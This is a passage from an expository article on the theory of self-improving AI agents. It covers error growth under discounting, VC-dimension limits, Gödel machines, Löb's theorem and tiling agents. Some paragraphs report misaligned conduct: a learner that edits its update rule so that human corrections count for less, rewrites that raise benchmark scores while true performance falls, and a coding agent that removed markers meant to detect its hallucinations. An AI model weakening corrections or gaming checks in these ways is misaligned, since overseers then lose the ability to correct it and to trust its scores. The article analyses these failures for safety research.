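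Expected loss can also grow much more slowly than the bound allows. The series of 44 policies places the failure where discounting makes it just small enough to ignore, and there is no obvious reason why real mistakes would be timed like this. A working machine might instead have a one in a thousand chance at each step of a glitch that makes it select the idling policy. Its loss at the start is 0.089, so it meets the same condition. Its expected loss rises almost linearly at first, by about 0.01 per step, and is only about 0.5 at step 45, though it reaches 6.4 by step 1,000. This machine is also certain to fail eventually, but its designers have much more time to notice.

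Tětek and colleagues calculate the effect of random errors only for wrong utility and wrong belief. In their utility example, each score is randomly too high or too low by ε, and the agent breaks ties badly. Its expected loss is ε/(2(1 − γ)), or 0.5 for the usual values of ε and γ, which is a quarter of the worst case. A similar example for belief gives a loss of about 1. These losses are smaller than the worst-case bounds but depend on ε and γ in much the same way.

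Tětek and colleagues only suspect that a range of realistic models would show similar growth for suboptimal choices. The machine with the glitch is a simple case in which the growth is not exponential, so whether it is exponential must depend on when mistakes occur and how they affect later choices. Tětek and colleagues defend studying the worst case because it shows whether a formal guarantee is possible, which matters for powerful systems that act on their own. One bad agent that satisfies the condition is enough to rule out a guarantee. Estimating how often bad agents like this would arise requires a model of where their errors come from.

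### What the discount factor stands for

If the discount factor reflects what people really care about, the growing loss is not a concern. At step 1, someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values everything from step 45 on at less than 0.1, and the agent has given that person nearly all the attainable value.

Engineers often discount for a different reason, namely that planning far ahead takes too much computation. Suppose the people who use the machine with 44 working policies discount by 0.99. By their standard, the machine loses about 64 out of a possible 100. A perfect optimizer with γ = 0.9 would lose nothing in this task, because working is best at every step whatever the discount factor. The short planning horizon does harm here only because the machine also accepts small losses, and its discounting gives distant losses little weight.

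People at step 45 have reason to complain even if everyone discounts by 0.9 per step. They discount from step 45, and the machine delivers none of the discounted utility of 10 they could have had. Tětek and colleagues take this view when they measure performance for future stakeholders who share the original utility function.

One proposal is to study agents that plan for a fixed number of steps without discounting. The argument behind the main bound still applies, but a loss of δ at step t now counts as δ at the start, so the expected loss never exceeds ε. An agent with 1,000 steps and ε = 10 could work for 990 steps and idle for the last ten, losing everything still attainable at step 991, which is only ten parcels. The exponential growth therefore comes from discounting, though a planner without discounting has to consider distant steps as carefully as near ones.

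### Rewrites that make learning harder

Tětek and colleagues treat the agent's errors in knowledge as given. An agent that learns can reduce them, unless it rewrites itself in a way that makes learning harder. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) studies when this happens. The learner in the paper predicts labels from examples and can change its update rule, its architecture or the family of prediction rules it chooses from.

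The *VC dimension* of a family of rules measures its size as the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above c" can give one number either label. But they can't label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no", so their VC dimension is 1. A family with a high dimension can fit almost any data, so a good fit is weak evidence that a rule will work on new examples.

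Wang and colleagues prove that some fixed number of examples is enough for learning, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if all the families of rules the agent can reach by rewriting itself, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because an agent that can switch between infinitely many single-rule families, each of dimension 0, may be able to fit anything. One of their examples is a learner that separates points with polynomials and raises the degree whenever this increases its utility. Each increase may look sensible, but without a limit on the degree, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

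The proposed *Two-Gate* test accepts a rewrite only if it meets two conditions. First, the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2e + τ, where e is the likely maximum gap between validation error and true error for any permitted rule, and τ is a safety margin. Second, the new family must lie inside a larger family with a limited VC dimension, which the designers fix before they look at the validation data. Each accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ, because the two validation errors being compared can be off by at most 2e in total. If τ = 0.02, an agent that starts with an error of 0.30 and could reach 0.10 at best can therefore make at most ten rewrites.

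The rule would have stopped the parcel machine at W_1, because W_2 delivers no more parcels than W_1. But the rule also rejects many useful changes. With a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 validation examples, e is roughly 0.1, ignoring constant factors, so the rule accepts a rewrite only if it lowers the validation error by more than 0.2.

The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gates. If it can, something must check its changes to the gates too, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully solve this regress. They also assume that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect the data it receives.

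Their negative result, like the bound for ε-optimizers, is about guarantees. Large neural networks often predict well even though their VC dimension is too high for this theory to guarantee it. To prove that an agent will keep enlarging its family without limit, Wang and colleagues assume a utility function that directly rewards larger capacity. An agent without such a reward may stop earlier.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, applies the idea to human correction. It describes a learner that receives both task rewards and corrections from people, and edits its update rule so that corrections count for less and less. If each edit reduced their weight by 5%, corrections would have about a tenth of their original effect after 44 edits, and the learner could still be improving at its task. This would also undermine the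 remedy Tětek and colleagues hope for, since people can only repair a deteriorating agent if it still responds to their corrections. Wang and colleagues recommend testing how strongly a standard set of corrections changes the agent, and reserving some of its capacity for later corrections.

### Improvements that a test cannot check

Many self-improving systems accept a rewrite if it raises their score on a benchmark. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a system can pass this test every time and still get worse. The benchmark consists of several tasks with a time limit, while the true score counts every task that the program would eventually solve. With ten tasks, the proof's sequence of programs runs as follows:

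| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks not solved | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program faster at one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. The benchmark score reflects the gain but not the loss, because the slow solution exceeded the time limit and never counted. Like the discount factor in the parcel example, the time limit hides the loss from whoever decides on the next rewrite.

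This doesn't contradict the finding that errors in utility don't grow with time. That finding requires the agent's scores to be close to the correct ones everywhere, but here the benchmark gives the first program 0 when its true score is 10. It also requires a perfect optimizer. If a program that solves all ten tasks quickly were available, a perfect optimizer of the benchmark would choose it at once and get the maximum on both scores. The system in the proof instead accepts any improvement, however small, and moves step by step in the wrong direction.

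*The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks once the limit was long enough for the slow solutions. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these checks.

Self-rewriting coding agents use tests of this kind. The best known, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), changes its own code and evaluates the new versions on programming tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. The blog post *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that one coding agent raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 17% to 53% without a human engineer changing its code. Another went from 20%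 to 50% on a benchmark, but it also learned to remove the markers meant to detect its hallucinations. An agent's scores can rise even as it suffers the kind of loss in the table above, so higher scores can't show whether it still does what its designers wanted. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites one study in which measures of alignment shifted over a limited number of updates, and describes the effect of longer sequences as an open question.

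## Trusting a successor whose reasoning cannot be fully predicted

To use the realistic value function, an agent has to know what a selected policy would do after every history. This requirement is reasonable if the successor is simple, but not if the agent rewrites itself to think better, because an agent that could already work out every choice of a better planner wouldn't need one. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't predict its further thoughts, but it would stop now if it expected to spend that minute trying to lose.

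*Vingean reflection*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is an agent's reasoning about a later self whose reasoning it cannot fully predict. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, asks how to make this reliable even if the later versions are far more intelligent than the first. In most of the work on this question, the agent proves a general property of its successor instead of predicting each action.

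### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of its initial software acts in the world, for example by running an ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment.

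The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of a *target theorem*:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the present program at time t)

Here u is the machine's expected utility from then on. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. The proof only has to establish which side is larger. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a moment's work, even if nobody can calculate either value.

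The right side of the target theorem covers everything the present program might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite takes the parcel machine one step, during which it delivers nothing, then raises the chance of a delivery to 0.7 but deletes the proof searcher. This rewrite is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, compared with 6 for never changing. But if, at the next step, the searcher would find a similar rewrite that raises the chance to 0.9, carrying on is worth 0.6 + 0.81 × 9 = 7.89. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and the machine should wait. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

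The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. This isn't always enough, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. The argument needs the axioms to be *sound*, meaning that everything they prove is true. People who study the machine from outside can assume this, but the machine has difficulty when it must assume the same of a successor that uses the same axioms.

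### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. The standard example is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A theory like ZFC can also express claims about its own proofs, such as "T proves φ", where φ is any sentence.

One might expect T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ, since this only expresses that T's proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that T proves it only for those sentences φ that T proves anyway. The argument uses a sentence L, constructed so that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Then:

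1. Suppose T proves L. It then also proves the equivalent sentence "if T proves L, then φ".
2. T can verify the proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Together with step 1, this gives a proof of φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
4. By the assumption, T can go from "T proves φ" to φ. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L.
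5. So T does prove L, and by steps 1 and 2 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to T proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any theory that does so also proves 0 = 1.

### A safe rewrite that the agent cannot approve

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, applied this to agents that see their own later versions as part of the environment, as in Orseau and Ring's model. They simplify that model so that the agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves its own program, and EU(o, a) is the expected utility of everything that follows. The agent has three parts:

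- A *fallback policy* gives a default action for every observation.
- A *suggester*, which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes an action together with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least that of the default.
- A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default.

Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

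Let the parcel machine be such an agent, with "work" as its default. It considers installing a faster suggester and leaving everything else unchanged. This could do harm only if the new machine took some action worse than working. The old verifier therefore needs a proof in T that it won't:

1. The new machine's code shows that it will either work or take an action for which its verifier has accepted a proof.
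2. If it works, its action is obviously as good as working.
3. If it does something else, T proves that this action is at least as good as working.
4. The action is therefore at least as good as working.

Step 4 requires the principle "if T proves it, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for every possible action only if T also proves that every action is at least as good as working. A sound theory cannot prove this, because idling once and then working is worth 5.4 instead of 6. The machine therefore has to keep its slow suggester. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) had already described this difficulty and named it the *Löbian obstacle*.

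The machine could avoid step 4 by working out the new machine's action for each observation and proving that each action is good, but it would then have to do all of the new suggester's work in advance.

Schmidhuber argued that the limits of provability should not worry us, because people cannot do much either when a rewrite cannot be proved useful. The faster suggester is a counterexample. A person can approve it immediately if they believe that ZFC is sound, which ZFC itself cannot prove.

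Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which by default continues as a Gödel machine. It can't prove its axioms consistent, so it can't rule out that, if it continued, it would later accept an invalid conclusion and happen to adopt the best possible program as a result. It therefore can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

This doesn't block every rewrite. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest reward, so any delay loses reward. Similarly, a rewrite that made the parcel machine deliver every parcel from now on would be worth 10, while a machine that waited a step could get at most 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, whatever its later proofs led it to do. But a rewrite that raised the chance of a delivery to 0.7 would be worth only 7. To prove that this rewrite is better than waiting, the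 machine would have to show which rewrites its own searcher will not accept later.

### The button that nobody presses

One can construct T to include the missing principle as an axiom, so that T's own proofs count as reliable, but by Löb's theorem T then proves every sentence, including false ones. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example that doesn't depend on the details of formal logic.

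An agent's goal is that it presses a certain button at least once, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, it can press or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. Pressing has utility 1 and is the default. At step 1, the agent's reasoning about waiting runs as follows:

1. The same program will choose again at step 2.
2. It will either press the button or find a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
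3. Such a proof is reliable, so in the second case some later version will press the button.
4. Either way the agent eventually presses the button, so waiting also has utility 1.

The verifier accepts any action that is at least as good as the default, so the agent waits, relying on a later version of itself to press the button. At step 2 nothing has changed, so it waits again for the same reason. It never presses the button and gets utility 0. This is the *procrastination paradox*.

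If T is ZFC, the argument fails at step 3, so the suggester has no valid proof and the agent presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox. A remedy that lets agents trust their successors may bring the paradox back.

The earlier models rule out this argument by discounting. The value V of waiting forever has to satisfy V = γV, and with γ = 0.9 the only solution is V = 0. Without discounting, the equation is V = V, which every number satisfies, including the 1 that the agent arrives at. With discounting, pressing now is also worth 1 and pressing later at most 0.9, so an agent with reliable proofs would press at once. Discounting doesn't help an agent whose theory proves every sentence, because the suggester may still find a "proof" that waiting is better.

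### Remedies that keep formal proof

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let T_0 be ZFC, and let each T_{n+1} be T_n together with the axioms "if T_n proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T_7 can approve a successor that uses T_6, because T_7 includes the assumption that T_6's proofs are reliable. That successor can approve one that uses T_5. After seven rewrites the agent is back to ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Starting with T_1000 raises the limit to 1,000 rewrites, but each successor can still prove less than the one before.

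A more promising remedy uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. It works only for claims that a single counterexample could refute, such as "the machine never jams the belt". These claims have the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for each number ℓ. The restriction excludes "the agent eventually presses the button", the claim on which the procrastination paradox depends, because no finite period of waiting could refute it.

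Fallenstein and Soares outline, without a full proof, how this remedy can also handle expected utility if the agent discounts the future. Steps beyond some point can then change the total by only a small, known amount, so the comparison with the default can be stated in the required form. The utilities and discount factors must be rational numbers that a computer can calculate.

Solving these two problems does not give an agent full trust in itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post about a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists further cases:

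- *The notebook problem.* An agent proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it down. A week later it reads the note and concludes that it must have proved φ. It still can't conclude φ, for the usual Löbian reason.
- *The imitation problem.* An agent sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, settle on an action. It knows that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but it can't use this to save itself the calculation.
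- *The AI suicide problem.* An agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself, because it cannot prove that it will be safe in future.

Agents that hand over to a different theory at each step avoid the last problem by creating successors, but they want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. Another design, *model polymorphism*, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one, so it fails the imitation test.

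For the notebook problem, Nik Weaver proposed that the agent act on "T proves φ" as it would on φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. This lets the agent use its notes but doesn't remove the original obstacle.

A commenter on the post doubted that an agent should pass the imitation test. If someone told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, the agent would infer that the action was safe and take it, although nobody had checked. A later revision of the post requires that the copy reached its decision without imitating anyone. This requirement would also block the reasoning in the button example, where no version ever does the work that the others rely on.

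### Trust based on expected utility

Real agents, including today's self-rewriting coding agents, mostly rely on tests and estimates instead of proofs. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use logic when very high confidence is needed. If each of 1,000 rewrites independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be only about 37%.

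They also point out that using probabilities doesn't automatically remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it has its own version of the procrastination paradox.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, are more hopeful. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and look for conditions under which an agent does not want to change its later self. They say that a set of properties *tiles* if it persists in this way. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they respond to each observation in the way they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

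In one version of this theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, an assumption similar to modification-independence. Every self-modifying policy then has the same utility as some fixed policy that behaves the same way, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has worked out all its responses in advance doesn't need to trust anyone.

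In the other version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately. For example, the parcel machine knows that heavy parcels will arrive later and that the left belt carries them successfully with probability 0.6, but it hasn't yet worked out how well the right belt does. It can rewrite itself now to always use the left belt for heavy parcels, or leave the choice open. If it expects its later choice to succeed with probability 0.7, it leaves the choice open, even though it can't predict which belt it will use. If it expected only 0.5, it would rewrite itself.

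Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a rewrite, under five assumptions. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. A rewrite that fixes a later response is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then giving that response anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available pair of present and later responses.
3. The agent expects at least as much from whatever later response its own calculation of the best pair will select.
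4. It expects that choosing the later response separately will lead to the same response.
5. It knows that it will choose in this way, so it gains nothing by fixing the response now.

The remaining assumption is that each rewrite fixes only one response and can't force further rewrites.

Step 3 is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They say the step almost violates a principle, which they credit to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that results of this kind must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do.

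Step 4 can fail as well. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it picks green on the other occasion is below one third, red has the higher expected payoff. A UDT 1.0 agent can therefore choose red both times, and it would have a reason to rewrite itself into the version that chooses a whole policy.

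The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to the results of its own calculations. Demski and colleagues do this with *logical induction*, a method by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) for reasoning with limited computing power. Ordinary probability theory requires that no set of bets the agent would accept can guarantee it a loss. Because an agent can't know all the consequences of its beliefs, logical induction requires only that such bets are not easy to find.

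Demski and colleagues say logical induction has properties that address this kind of self-reference, but they don't yet have a tiling theorem for it. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An updateless agent acts on what it would have committed to at the start, so it would rely on these early beliefs, which are its worst.

An unsigned online note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption in step 3. It shows that if the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, no rewrite can look more than ε better than keeping the present rule. It then argues that for a certain kind of learning agent, the average error over time falls to zero, though this still requires conditions on the world or on how the agent explores.

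An average error that falls to zero also allows occasional large errors. If the agent badly misjudged its later self only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average would still approach zero, but a single permanent rewrite at one of those steps could ruin the agent. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences. They expect realistic theorems will always need some limits on self-modification.

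In economics, *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) models trust that a successor will cooperate, rather than trust that its reasoning is sound. Its agents play a prisoner's dilemma in sequence, across generations, and remember only one period. They form beliefs about one another by fitting a simplified model to past behaviour, with a penalty for complexity. Cooperation is possible in far fewer cases than in the standard equilibrium used for comparison, which suggests that coarse predictions alone can undermine trust.

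### Choosing the best program from outside

Orseau and Ring's definition seems to avoid both failures that Fallenstein and Soares describe. It scores an initial program by what the environment later produces from it, so no program has to prove anything about its successors. A program that presses the button at step 1 scores better than one that always waits, regardless of what either can prove. Orseau and Ring consider choosing the best initial program to be exactly the goal of people trying to build a general AI.

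This defines the best program, but the programmers still have to find it. Like the parcel machine, they can't work out in advance every choice made by a program that will become more capable than they are. If they believe that ZFC is sound, they can approve a program whose verifier uses ZFC, just as an agent with T_1 can approve a successor with T_0. But that program can't use the same argument to approve a successor that also uses ZFC.

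Some programs never need to improve themselves. The block of four cells in an empty Game of Life, for example, does as well as possible without changing. But if a short initial program can do well only by improving itself, it needs a rule for which successors to accept. Löb's theorem limits a rule that demands proof, and a rule that accepts small estimated losses can lead to the growing losses that Tětek and colleagues describe. The definition can rank such rules by their results, but it doesn't provide one. Fallenstein and Soares observe that a self-improving AI has the same goal as its programmers when it chooses its next version. It has to make that choice from inside the environment, with the theory it already has.
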